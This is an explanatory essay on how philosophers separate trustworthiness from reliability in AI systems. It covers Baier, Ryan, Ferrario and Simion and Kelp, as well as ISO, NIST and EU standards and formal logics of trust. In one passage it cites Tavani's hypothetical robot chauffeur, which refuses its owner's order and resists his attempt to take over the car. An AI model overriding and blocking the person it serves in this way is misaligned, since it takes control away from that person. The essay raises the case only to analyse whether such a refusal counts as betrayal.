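# Trustworthy or merely reliable: how philosophers distinguish the two for AI systems, and how logicians have tried to formalise trustworthiness

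## Trust, reliance, and systems whose output varies

Trustworthiness is the property of deserving trust. Reliability is the tendency of a person, machine or organisation to behave as expected or required, under stated conditions and over time. The two words overlap in everyday speech, and the engineers who write standards for artificial intelligence (AI) usually treat reliability as one component of trustworthiness. Many philosophers distinguish the two more sharply, arguing that a thing can lack what trust requires no matter how reliable it is. Logicians have built formal systems in which one can prove or refute the statement that a process is trustworthy, even when the process gives different outputs on different runs.

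### Relying on a clock, trusting a friend

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way. Suppose a traveller with an early train to catch sets an alarm clock for six, and a friend promises to phone at six as well. If neither rings, the traveller will be annoyed about the clock but will have a complaint against the friend, who owes at least an apology. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), treated this difference in reaction as a mark of trust. She wrote that people who trust can find themselves "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed".

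Baier traced the reaction to what the person was counting on. On her account, trust is reliance on someone's good will, while mere reliance can rest on habit, fear, or any other motive compatible with ill will. We can therefore merely rely on people, as we do on things. In Baier's example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits, and if he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them without letting them down. Baier also wrote that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." For example, shoppers who learn that somebody has poisoned food on the shelves may keep buying it because they count on the new security guards to frighten the poisoner off.

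Good will alone does not make someone trustworthy. A babysitter who decides, with the best intentions, to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way. Baier analyses trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has some discretion over how to look after it. On this account, trustworthiness includes knowing the limits of what one has been trusted to do. Someone who confides in a friend, for example, expects her to listen and keep the matter private, and leaves her some judgement about when to share it, but does not expect her to go and remove the cause of the trouble.

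Later writers often reduced the test to betrayal alone, which *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* sets out to correct. A goalkeeper who trusted a defender to cover the near post feels let down when the defender fails to, but "betrayed" would be far too strong. An author who misses a journal's deadline also lets the editor down, whereas finishing the article and sending it to a rival journal would be a betrayal. According to the paper, all trust is reliance within a joint enterprise, but betrayal requires an enterprise that depends on loyalty. Parents also sometimes lend a teenager the car, half expecting the worst, in the hope that the gesture will make the child more responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* counts this "therapeutic trust" as a likely exception to the betrayal test. The test is better used as a sign of trust than as a definition of it. For machines, the useful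 distinction is between disappointment and a grievance, which need not amount to betrayal.

Most philosophers accept that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", as Katherine Hawley puts it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but they disagree about what the factor is. Russell Hardin argues that it is self-interest. On his view, trustworthy people treat the other party's interests as part of their own because they want the relationship to last. The encyclopedia's counterexample is an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes to daydream about them. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. Baier's proposal, good will, faces other objections. We seem to trust strangers without presuming that they wish us well, and a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim.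 Some writers propose a moral motive such as integrity instead, while Hawley appeals to commitments rather than motives.

"Risk-assessment" theories of trust leave out the extra factor. They hold that to trust someone is to judge that relying on them carries little risk, whatever their motives. Critics object that these theories fail to distinguish trust from reliance, as the employer example illustrates. But a machine without motives could easily be trusted in this sense, which helps to explain why similar views recur in writing about AI.

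Whether a machine could satisfy the others depends partly on what kinds of thing can be trusted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports that Karen Jones held in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". Her broad notion of an agent includes firms and government bodies. So even someone who denies that software can let people down could still say that the company that sold it let them down.

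### The same words in standards and regulation

AI researchers also distinguish trust from trustworthiness, although they seldom ask whether a disappointed user has a grievance. In *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, Peters and Visser (2023) describe trust as a user's attitude, a willingness to rely on a system when there is some risk, and trustworthiness as the property of the system that justifies this attitude. People often trust untrustworthy systems and ignore trustworthy ones. Psychologists who study trust between people divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Peters and Visser note that automation researchers replace ability with performance, and benevolence and integrity with process and purpose. The purpose a designer gives a machine is a rather weak substitute for benevolence.

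The most general official definition of trustworthiness comes from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Their vocabulary TS 5723, *Trustworthiness* (2022), defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Its fifteen example characteristics, from accountability to usability, include reliability. It defines reliability in cybersecurity as "consistent intended behaviour and results", and for systems in general as the ability to perform "as required, without failure" over a given time and under given conditions. It defines robustness separately, as the ability to maintain a level of performance in a variety of circumstances. ISO (2022) lists this first edition as published and at the "close of review" stage, after which ISO decides whether to confirm, revise or withdraw a document.

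ISO and IEC depart from the philosophers by making verifiability part of trustworthiness itself. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who trusts must accept some vulnerability, and beyond a certain point, the more one monitors people, the less one trusts them. The two positions are compatible, since a buyer can inspect a product once and then stop watching it, but they are harder to reconcile when a system needs constant monitoring.

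In the United States, the reference text is the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for voluntary use. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* lists seven characteristics that a trustworthy system should have. It should be: valid and reliable; safe; protective of privacy; able to resist attacks and recover from mishaps; fair, with harmful bias kept in check; explainable and interpretable, so that users can learn how it works and make sense of its output; and accountable and transparent.

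NIST takes the system definition of reliability from ISO and IEC. It makes "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthiness and depicts it as the base for the other characteristics. NIST writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", and it expects trade-offs between them. For example, a technique that protects privacy can reduce accuracy when data are scarce. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework for public comment. The draft's title, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

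The European Union started earlier, with the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a High-Level Expert Group. The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, with robustness covering the social environment as well as the technology. It sets seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety (which includes reliability), privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, the well-being of society, and accountability. The guidelines are not binding, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 has since turned much of their content into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, as Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) describe in *Update Opacity*. They read the Act as using correct functioning as a stand-in for trustworthiness, so that a system counts as trustworthy in a given context if it continues to meet explicit requirements there.

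All three official texts add to reliability, mostly with other qualities of the system such as security or fairness, but none of them adds a motive. The philosopher Mark Ryan objects to the EU guidelines for this reason, arguing that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy. Accountability fits least well on these lists, because a program cannot answer for what it did. ISO and IEC allow for this by applying trustworthiness to organisations as well as to products, services, technology and data.

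### Where the variation comes from

"Performing as required" is easy to check in a machine that does the same thing every time. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, contrasts conventional software, which engineers can mostly describe as deterministic, with AI systems, which are probabilistic by nature. A non-deterministic process can give different outputs for the same input.

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, fits that description. At each step it computes a probability for every word or fragment of a word that could come next, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1, about one in ten users who ask that question will get the wrong city. Operators can have the software always pick the most likely word instead, but this makes the text more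 monotonous.

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example CVs into "invite" and "reject". It usually gives the same CV the same label every time, so it is deterministic if "the input" means a particular CV. But nobody fixes in advance which applicants will turn up, and Wing describes real-world data as "just points in a probability space". If "the input" means "the next applicant", the label varies from run to run and has a probability, much like the language model's next word. Logicians often adopt this second description, which lets them use the same mathematics for classifiers and language models.

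An update to a system can also change the output it gives for the same input. Ferrario and Hatherley are concerned with expert users who cannot explain such changes. An outsider who sees only a few outputs may have trouble distinguishing these changes from chance variation.

### Probability, frequency and a 95% interval

The frequency of an outcome in a record of trials can differ from the probability that the process produces it. A fair coin lands heads with probability 0.5, yet 100 tosses produce exactly 50 heads only about 8% of the time. The observed frequency tends to get closer to the probability as the number of tosses grows. Testers of an opaque system, one whose inner workings they cannot inspect or follow, can observe only the frequency. They compare it with a reference distribution, meaning the probabilities that the process ought to show or that they assume it has. The reference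 is obvious for a coin, but for a program that screens job applicants somebody has to choose it, and statistics cannot determine which one to choose.

Suppose a coin of unknown make gives 58 heads in 100 tosses. A common way to say how far this pins down the true probability is a 95% confidence interval. With observed frequency f and n tosses, the usual approximation is

f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n).

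Here the square root is about 0.049 and the margin about 0.097, so the interval runs from 0.48 to 0.68. It contains 0.5, so a fair coin remains a reasonable explanation. If the coin gives 580 heads in 1,000 tosses, the frequency is the same but the margin shrinks to about 0.031. The interval then runs from 0.55 to 0.61, which excludes 0.5, so a fair coin looks like a poor explanation.

The 95% means that if many people each tossed the coin 100 times and worked out an interval by the same method, about 95 in every 100 of those intervals would contain the true probability. It does not follow that the interval from 0.48 to 0.68 has a 95% chance of containing it. A verdict on a system whose output varies therefore depends on the system, the number of runs the tester made, and how large a gap the tester will accept.

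### What a logic consists of

A logic has three parts. The first is a language, which consists of symbols and a grammar that determines which strings of symbols are sentences. The second is a class of models, which are mathematical structures that make each sentence true or false (in machine learning, a "model" is instead a trained program). For example, three tosses of a coin can produce eight sequences. If each sequence is a model, the sentence "the first or the second toss landed heads" is true in six of them. Many logics of trust use models that contain several possible worlds. Each world is a complete way things could turn out, such as one of the eight sequences.

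The third part is a set of proof rules, which allow steps from some sentences to others based only on their form. For example, one rule allows the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A system is sound if its rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion in any model. A rule that allowed the step from "B" and "if A then B" to "A" would be unsound. Given that a coin lands heads if it has two heads, and that it landed heads, the rule would let us conclude that it has two heads, which is false if the coin is an ordinary one. A system is complete if it can prove every conclusion that is true in all models where the premises are true. A system with only the first rule would be sound but incomplete, because it could not prove "A" from "A and B", even though "A" is true in every model where "A and B" is true.

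Computer scientists already use such tools to check software. They write M ⊨ P when a program or system M satisfies a property P, such as that its parts never block one another permanently. For machine learning, Wing proposes writing D, M ⊨ P, which means that the trained model M has the property P given assumptions D about the data. One of the logics of trustworthiness compares a reference probability with an observed frequency. Its rules derive the verdict Trust when the gap between the two is within a threshold and UTrust when the gap exceeds it.

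Soundness guarantees only that, if the premises are true, a derived verdict is correct by the logic's own definition of trustworthiness, which may itself be a poor one. Wing raises a version of this worry about the data, asking how anyone can trust the specification of D, and adds that properties such as transparency or ethics may be impossible to formalise. Good will, which she does not list, looks at least as hard to formalise.

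We can therefore ask two questions about every account of trustworthiness, philosophical or logical. The first is what a thing must have, beyond reliability, to deserve trust. The answer could be a motive, a commitment, further technical qualities, a record of passed tests, or nothing at all. The second is which thing has it. An engineer may certify a single trained program, while the person whose application it rejected may have a grievance only against the employer who used it or the company that sold it.

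## Ryan's argument that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy

The European Commission's expert group said in its 2019 guidelines that the people and organisations behind an AI system, the social and technical arrangements around it, and the technology itself should all be trustworthy. Mark Ryan does not object to trusting people or organisations, but denies that anyone can properly trust the technology. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that the field should drop the phrase "trustworthy AI" or replace it with "reliable AI".

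Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group, had already called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". The objection is that the phrase makes a category mistake by applying trustworthiness to something that can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. If so, a program that gives bad advice is merely unreliable.

Ryan's article is about narrow AI, systems that people design for specific or limited tasks, such as detecting insurance fraud. Ryan excludes general AI, which could handle unfamiliar tasks without help, as humans do, on the grounds that it was still speculative.

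### What three accounts of trust demand

Ryan starts from what the main accounts of trust have in common. If A trusts B to do something, A is confident that B will do it, believes B is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if B does not. For example, if a friend in poor physical shape promises to climb Mount Everest with us, we may believe he means to keep his word and still not trust him to reach the summit.

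AI can meet these three conditions. Passengers can be confident in a self-driving car, its engineers can make it competent, and the passengers are vulnerable to its mistakes. Ryan treats a lack of competence as an engineering problem, and thinks public confidence may grow as it did with trains and telephones.

The accounts differ over B's reasons for acting. The rational account, like the "risk-assessment" theories, leaves them out, so A only needs B to have a high enough chance of success.

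The affective account follows Baier and Karen Jones in making good will essential. B must care about A's interests and act partly because A is counting on B. B may have other motives too, but good will should be prominent. A woman who stays faithful only because she does not want to look for a new flat fails this test.

On the normative account, A expects something of B in the way we expect people to keep promises. B must understand that expectation, be free to decide whether to meet it, and be someone A can fairly blame for failing. The freedom matters because a trustworthy person sometimes ought to break a confidence. For example, if a friend confides that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement, we should tell the police.

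Ryan argues that AI fails the affective account because it has no feelings, so nothing it decides matters to it. Engineers can program it to display gratitude, but it will not be grateful. AI also fails the normative account because it cannot bear responsibility. It meets the rational account, but Ryan holds that this account describes reliance rather than trust.

One reason is that, in a version of the employer example, a sexist employer behaves well only because he fears legal sanctions. Ryan also draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who observes that competent judges with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is but may differ about whether to trust them. People also make peace treaties with those who have broken their trust.

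The treaty example is weaker evidence against the rational account than the employer example. A defender of the account can reply that a prediction need not rest on past behaviour alone, and that a government with a poor record may now have good reasons to keep the peace. The employer example is harder to answer, because better predictions of the employer's behaviour would not make him any more trustworthy.

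### The argument step by step

Ryan does not number the steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A thing can be trustworthy only if people can trust it without making a mistake about what kind of thing it is.
2. To trust a thing is to expect it to act from good will, or from a commitment for which it is answerable. To expect only that it will act, whatever its reasons, is to rely on it.
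3. Only something that can feel and care can act from good will, and AI cannot feel or care.
4. Only something that we can properly hold responsible is answerable for a commitment, and we cannot properly hold AI responsible.
5. Therefore AI is not trustworthy, however reliable it may be.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 has to mention mistakes because people do form attachments to machines. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh speaks of "quasi-trust" in robots that appear to us as social beings. Ryan accepts that people can have this attitude but calls it misplaced trust, which can deceive them about the machine's abilities.

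Ryan supports the argument with Baier's test of betrayal, by which a broken lift, like an alarm clock that fails to ring, only disappoints us. Herman Tavani imagines a harder case, in which a driverless car has a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani orders it to run a red light because his wife urgently needs to get to a hospital. It refuses, and resists his attempt to take over the car. Tavani feels let down, but concedes that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, because the software left Johnny-Bot no alternative.

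This case does not independently support Ryan's premises 3 and 4. Baier counted feeling let down, as well as betrayed, among the marks of trust, and Tavani does feel let down. To dismiss that feeling as misplaced, Ryan has to appeal to Johnny-Bot's lack of feelings and responsibility, which restates the two premises. One can also define betrayal so that software is capable of it. *A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models* (Ryder, 2026) defines it in terms of function and reliability, without appealing to mental states or moral intent. Ryan could accept everything Ryder reports about language models and still object to the word "betrayal".

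### Who answers for a crash

Ryan's second objection to the phrase "trustworthy AI" is that it moves responsibility away from the makers. This objection is partly a reply to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that learning machines leave a gap in responsibility because nobody controls them well enough to be fairly blamed. Ryan thinks companies should answer for their products even when these behave unexpectedly. If a software fault makes a self-driving car crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to excuse itself by saying that the car makes its own decisions.

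Ryan applies the same reasoning to machines that are part of a larger organisation. Tavani and Jeff Buechner had argued that we can trust networks of people and software, such as the auction site eBay. Ryan replies that eBay's customers trust the company and its staff to deal with fraud, but merely rely on the website to work. Buechner and Tavani also observe that an airline passenger may resent the airline for poor service without resenting any particular employee. Ryan replies that if the resentment is directed at the airline as a whole, there is no reason to single out its software as something we trust.

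This objection is about how a phrase affects people, so one could test it by checking whether they blame manufacturers less after reading about "trustworthy" cars. Ryan offers examples but no such evidence. The EU guidelines use the phrase and also demand accountability from people, so one document can do both. Even if the phrase does lead people to blame companies less, that would be a reason to avoid it but would not show that calling AI trustworthy is false. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* shares the worry about accountability but predicts that people will keep using the term.

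### Must trust in a machine resemble trust in a person?

Ryan presents the definition behind premise 2 as an account of trust between persons. In *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) identify two assumptions in arguments of this kind. One concerns how trustworthy AI is related to trust between people, and the other is that we use "trust" literally when we speak of AI. They argue that giving up either is enough to answer the objection.

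Everyday speech gives them some support. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, separates interpersonal trust from "object trust", such as a skydiver's trust in a parachute. Pritchard agrees with Ryan that today's chatbots cannot deserve interpersonal trust. But a parachute can deserve object trust, which is largely reliance. Ryan and Pritchard disagree about whether the skydiver's attitude should be called "trust", but they need not disagree about any fact concerning parachutes.

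Pritchard nevertheless asks more of a trustworthy parachute than a high success rate. It must also be one that could not easily have failed. If a parachute opens 99% of the time but nearly jams on every jump because of a design flaw, Pritchard would not call it trustworthy. This requirement adds something to reliability without requiring a motive. Pritchard argues that generative AI also fails to meet it, even where its answers are usually accurate. Whether AI is even reliable, as Ryan allows, therefore depends on whether "reliable" means "usually right" or "not easily wrong".

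Zanotti, Petrolo, Chiffi and Schiaffonati give a fuller defence of the phrase in *Keep trusting!* (2023). They want a word for a system that meets ethical demands as well as performing accurately, and they think "trustworthy" serves the purpose. Of the seven EU requirements, only technical robustness and safety deals with how well a program performs. A program that detects skin cancer may do well in tests and still do worse on dark skin, because its developers trained it mostly on pictures of light skin. It may also give no explanation for its diagnoses, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a wrong one.

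They therefore distinguish trust in humans from trust in AI. Both start from reliability, add something to it, and give some assurance to a person taking a risk. The addition is a motive or a moral obligation in humans, and a set of features such as fairness, transparency and respect for the user's autonomy in AI. They do not extend the idea to lifts or thermostats, because AI systems act with more autonomy, often in ways that users cannot follow, and have a larger influence on people's lives.

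This answers the charge of nonsense, because the phrase has a clear definition, but it does less to show that we should call the result trust. Ryan could accept all the ethical demands and ask for AI that is reliable, fair and transparent. The four authors object that the notion of reliance leaves out risk and vulnerability, but a skydiver who relies on a parachute is very vulnerable. Their medical example is also partly about reliability, because a program that misses cancers on dark skin is unreliable for patients who have it. Transparency is a better example of a demand that goes beyond reliability. Again, both sides could agree on every fact about the program, and their disagreement is about which word would best serve doctors, patients and regulators.

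Other philosophers have tried replacing the word "trustworthy". In the slides for *Credible LLMs*, a November 2025 talk, Jörg Löschke of the University of Stuttgart agrees that AI cares about nothing and that reliability is not enough. But he considers "trustworthy" too broad a standard and would judge language models by their credibility instead.

### Trust as reliance with less checking

Ferrario's *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026, published online December 2025) rejects premise 2 more thoroughly. Ferrario argues that every proposal for what trust adds to reliance has counterexamples, so anyone who applies one to machines, whether to defend trust in AI or to rule it out, must justify that choice.

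Ferrario suggests that trust is a property of reliance that comes in degrees. Other things being equal, trust falls as the user spends more effort on checking and rises with the gain the user expects, which depends on the user's confidence in the system. On this view, anyone who relies on something trusts it to some degree. Mariarosaria Taddeo proposed a similar idea for digital settings in 2010, and Loi, Ferrario and Viganò gave it a mathematical form in 2023.

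Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob's reliance is "appropriate" if he follows the system when it is right and his own judgement when it is wrong. He manages this, but only by reading the documentation, interrupting colleagues for second opinions and asking an engineer to build him a special interface. His colleagues do equally well with much less effort, so they trust the system more than he does. If Bob learns from his checks how accurate the system is, he may check less in future, and his trust will rise.

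Ferrario considers a system trustworthy if its capabilities give people reasons to rely on it with a high level of trust. These capabilities include accuracy, safety, robustness, fairness and transparency. Ferrario says that reliability alone is not enough. A program that is accurate but gives doctors no good reason to relax their checks would presumably be reliable but not trustworthy. This is close to Ryan's conclusion, but it concerns the evidence that users have and does not involve good will.

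Researchers can measure checking, which gives this proposal an advantage over surveys of "trust in AI", which have used so many definitions that their results are hard to compare. But checking also depends on things other than trust. A doctor who stops checking because she is exhausted would count, other things being equal, as trusting the system more, even if her opinion of it has not changed. The women who work for the sexist employer might stop watching him because legal oversight makes it unnecessary, which would look like trust on Ferrario's measure. Ferrario could reply that the measure is for studying how people use AI and need not capture what we admire in a friend. He and Ryan can describe Bob in the same way and still disagree about whether to call it trust.

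Ferrario also doesn't specify what counts as a good enough reason to stop checking. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends the philosopher Sam Baron's claim that a sound inductive basis can justify trust even in a system that nobody can explain. Ryan would call such trust justified reliance.

### Would a moral machine help?

In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (2024), John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy agree with Ryan that the word "trustworthy" does not fit current AI. They argue that being trustworthy means doing the right thing for the right reasons, which current AI cannot do. They add that in many settings we would gain little from a machine that could.

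They discuss the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a program that helps American child welfare staff decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. It combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score of up to 20. If the score is above a threshold, an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise, a human screener decides. The screener may know things that aren't in the program's data, for example that two parents in a custody battle keep reporting each other.

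Families are at risk if the screener follows a wrong score or ignores a right one. Dorsch and Deroy ask us to imagine a morally perfect person in place of the program. The screener would still not know which scores to believe, because a person can be good without knowing which facts predict harm to a child. Learning that this person gave a score of 15 out of fear rather than sadness would also be of little help. The screener would benefit more from knowing whether the program's confidence in a score of 18 is 80% or only 20%, and how far that confidence would drop if a parent's recent drug charge were not on file.

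The proposal is sensible, but Dorsch and Deroy treat different kinds of number as if they were the same. One of their examples is the F1 score, which combines the share of a program's alarms that were correct with the share of real cases it caught. Engineers calculate this score over a whole set of test cases, so it is the same for every call, and the screener cannot use it to decide which calls to doubt. The screener could use the probability that the program assigns to each call, provided that predictions made with 80% confidence come true about 80% of the time.

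Dorsch and Deroy limit their claim to programs that engineers train on data with known correct answers. They think trust is useful in other cases. We might let a partner who has never cut hair give us a haircut, because we know they are careful and will do their best. Our trust in their character then makes up for the missing track record. Users of a general-purpose chatbot are often in a similar position, since nobody has tested it on their request and a good average score on other tasks is weak evidence that it will handle this one well. Dorsch and Deroy advise against using AI on tasks it wasn't trained for, but people often do.

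Even the screener has to count on someone to choose suitable measures and check that the test data resemble today's calls. Ryan would be content with that, because the trust is placed in people. Whether moral sensitivity in a machine would improve the screener's decisions is a factual question, unlike the dispute with Ferrario. An experiment could at least test the simpler claim that confidence scores and explanations improve those decisions.

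### A thermostat and a software agent

Premises 3 and 4 are partly about what AI systems are like, so they may be true of some and false of others. Nobody thinks a thermostat has motives in any sense that matters for trust, but an agent built on a language model is a less obvious case. In such an agent, the model repeatedly uses the results so far to choose the next step towards a goal, such as booking a trip. The same model may also write software and answer medical questions, so Ryan's definition of narrow AI fits it badly. His premises need a new defence for such systems.

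One answer is that nothing matters to the agent, just as nothing matters to the thermostat, even though the agent is more flexible. Ryan allows that engineers may give AI "motivational states", but denies that it can feel the satisfaction or suffering that comes from caring. Dorsch and Deroy argue that emotion requires a body that has to regulate itself to survive, which AI lacks.

Pritchard reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a source of information deserves interpersonal trust only if it presents what it believes to be true. He borrows Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but may feel betrayed when they learn that she does not believe them. Pritchard holds that a language model has learned to mimic human reasoning without understanding what it produces, and so believes nothing, which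 makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. He allows that future agents might be different, but doubts it because developers usually describe them as extensions of the same technology.

The opposite answer starts from how we explain behaviour. A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. We can describe this fully without saying that the thermostat wants the room to be warm. The travel agent's goal explains more of its behaviour. If an airline's website is down, the agent may try another airline or suggest a train, and an observer who knows the goal can predict this without knowing the program's code. If a motive is an internal state that steers behaviour towards a goal in varied circumstances, the agent has something like one. It may also change its plans when a customer writes that she is counting on it to get her to a funeral.

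Some researchers accept such explanations but attribute the motives to a character that the model is playing, aiming to explain its behaviour by intentions without crediting the model itself with mental states. In *Mask or Mind*, Berger and Dung (2026) observe that this view is increasingly influential, but they find that it has many versions, that researchers apply them inconsistently, and that it is unclear what each version predicts. For now, then, an agent's considerate behaviour is poor evidence for or against a mind behind it.

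The two answers use "motive" in different senses. If a motive is a state that steers behaviour, the thermostat plausibly has none, but many agents do. If a motive has to involve feeling, it is still safe to say that the thermostat has none, but whether an agent has any depends on whether it is conscious, and there is no agreed test for that. Ryan needs the second sense, so he also has to explain why good will must involve feeling. That is awkward because he leaves room for trust in companies, which have no feelings apart from those of their staff.

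The normative account gives Ryan a better explanation of why companies are different. A company can pay compensation, apologise and discipline its staff, so a customer with a grievance has someone to complain to. If a travel agent program books the wrong flight, the customer can point out the mistake and the program may correct it, which a thermostat could not do. But Dorsch and Deroy argue that blame is meant to shape a person's conscience, and that AI has no emotional and social self for blame to affect. They regard a machine's ability to correct its own errors as part of its reliability.

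## Simion and Kelp's account: trustworthiness as doing what the system is for

Ryan argues that AI cannot be trustworthy because it has no motives and cannot answer for a commitment. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, think that accounts requiring motives are modelled too closely on people. Their paper *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023) offers an account that is neutral on whether machines have a will or a character. Roughly, an AI system is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to do what it is for, and to do it in the proper way.

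### Two complaints about lists

Simion and Kelp start from official and corporate lists of trustworthy qualities, such as the EU's seven requirements. They first object that a list does not explain why its items belong on it. If a list includes explainability but not transparency, we cannot tell from it whether the omission is a mistake. A list may also fit every familiar system but fail for an unfamiliar one.

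They also complain that the lists ignore the difference between trustworthiness and mere reliability. This is less convincing, because fairness and accountability already go beyond reliability in the ordinary sense. The lists do fail to explain what those qualities have to do with trust, but that was the first complaint.

Simion and Kelp are not satisfied with the usual philosophical explanations of trustworthiness either. They argue that some self-driving cars are trustworthy and others are not, whether or not any car has good will. They quote Simon Blackburn's remark that we often trust "without knowing much about the psychology" of those we trust. The remark supports them only a little, because an airline passenger may know nothing about the pilot's motives and still assume that the pilot has some.

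Katherine Hawley's account comes closer to what Simion and Kelp want. On her view, trustworthy people avoid unfulfilled commitments, whatever their motives. AI systems do not literally commit themselves to anything, but we could treat a system's design as its commitments. Simion and Kelp reply with the example of a cancer-detection program whose faulty design leaves it unable to recognise the most common tumours. It works exactly as designed, so it would count as no less trustworthy than a program that finds them.

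Hawley can say that people take on further commitments when they enter a role, and perhaps a program does so by being a cancer detector. But if a program's commitments come from a design, these further commitments would have to come from a design for cancer detectors in general, and no such design exists. Hawley also allows people to be trustworthy by committing to very little. A self-driving car that refused every destination would never break a commitment, yet nobody would call it trustworthy.

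### From obligations to functions

Simion and Kelp's general account, which covers people as well as machines, replaces commitments with obligations. Someone is trustworthy to do something to the degree that she is disposed to fulfil her obligation to do it. A father who would always collect his children from school keeps that disposition on Sundays, when there is nobody to collect. A person is maximally trustworthy when the disposition is as strong as it can be, and less trustworthy the further it falls short of that.

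When we call someone trustworthy without naming a task, we mean that she comes close enough to maximal trustworthiness on every task that matters in the conversation. The context determines which tasks matter and how close is close enough. A trustworthy babysitter, for example, has to watch the children and feed them. A physician's patients and the people with a stake in her hospital may care about different parts of her work, so they could reach different verdicts about her without contradicting each other. Simion and Kelp do not propose a way to measure the strength of a disposition.

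The obligation separates trustworthiness from reliability. In an example from their earlier work, Ann buys her coffee at the same shop every morning. The owner can predict this, and may be disappointed if she goes elsewhere one day, but she has no obligation to buy from him, so her trustworthiness is not at issue.

Simion and Kelp derive a machine's obligations from two kinds of function. A design function is what the designers intended a thing to do, and it generates the norm that the thing should work as they intended. A thing can have a design function even if it fails to perform it. An etiological function is something that earlier things of the same type did, that brought a benefit, and that helps explain why the type still exists. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because our ancestors' hearts did so and kept them alive. A knife has both kinds of function, because its designer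 meant it to cut and because knives would not still be around if they had never cut anything.

An etiological function generates one norm for how a thing works and another for what results it produces. A heart should beat at a normal rate, and when it does so in normal conditions, connected to arteries and veins, it should pump blood. The proper way of working is whichever way fulfils the function reliably enough in normal conditions.

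An AI system is trustworthy at a task to the degree that it is disposed to meet the obligations these norms create. If the norms from its design and its history conflict, the historical ones take priority, because fulfilling the function comes first and designers tend to adopt whatever works better. The program that cannot detect common tumours meets every norm set by its design. But cancer detectors continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so the program violates a norm of its type and is less trustworthy than an ordinary detector.

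This solution works only if the program belongs to a type with a history. The first program of a new kind has only its design to determine what it is for, so if the design is bad, Simion and Kelp face the same problem as Hawley. A program that finds only rare tumours is also a poor cancer detector but may be an excellent rare-tumour detector. Simion and Kelp give no rule for choosing between these descriptions.

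The account does give them an answer to their first complaint. A quality belongs on the list for a system if the system needs it to meet its functional obligations. They suggest that a program that scores mortgage applicants should be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their score. A diagnostic program need not be explainable to patients, who would understand little of the explanation. Letting the list vary in this way is an advantage of the account. But lenders choose the scoring program, and they may keep using it only because it predicts who will repay. The applicants' need for an explanation does not by itself show that explanations help keep such programs in existence.

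### A classifier that reads the hospital's label

Suppose a company trains a classifier to find tumours on scans from a cancer centre and a general clinic. Each scan has the hospital's name printed in one corner. Nine in ten of the centre's scans show a tumour, compared with one in ten of the clinic's. The classifier learns to classify scans by the name rather than the tissue, so it labels every scan from the centre "tumour" and every scan from the clinic "clear". With 1,000 scans from each, the results are as follows.

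| Source of scans | Scans with a tumour | Tumours found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer centre | 900 | 900 | 900 of 1,000 |
| General clinic | 100 | 0 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Both together | 1,000 | 900 | 1,800 of 2,000 |

The classifier is right 90% of the time and finds 90% of the tumours. It will keep performing this well, and so is reliable, as long as the labels stay on and the two hospitals keep the same mix of patients. If someone shuffled the labels at random, its accuracy would fall to about 50%, no better than chance. It is already useless to a patient at the clinic, who will hear that her scan is clear whether or not she has cancer.

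On Simion and Kelp's account, the classifier's function as a cancer detector is to recognise tumours, because that is what keeps such programs in use. Whether it is trustworthy depends on whether its way of working would fulfil this function in normal conditions. If those are the conditions in which earlier detectors proved useful, they presumably include many hospitals with different labels, where reading the label fails. So the classifier is reliable under the test conditions but is not a trustworthy cancer detector. In *Trustworthy AI: responses to commentators*, Kelp and Simion (2024) write that trustworthy AI systems are disposed to do what they have the function of doing "in the way that they were designed or selected to". This later statement of the account supports the same verdict, because nobody designed the classifier to read labels.

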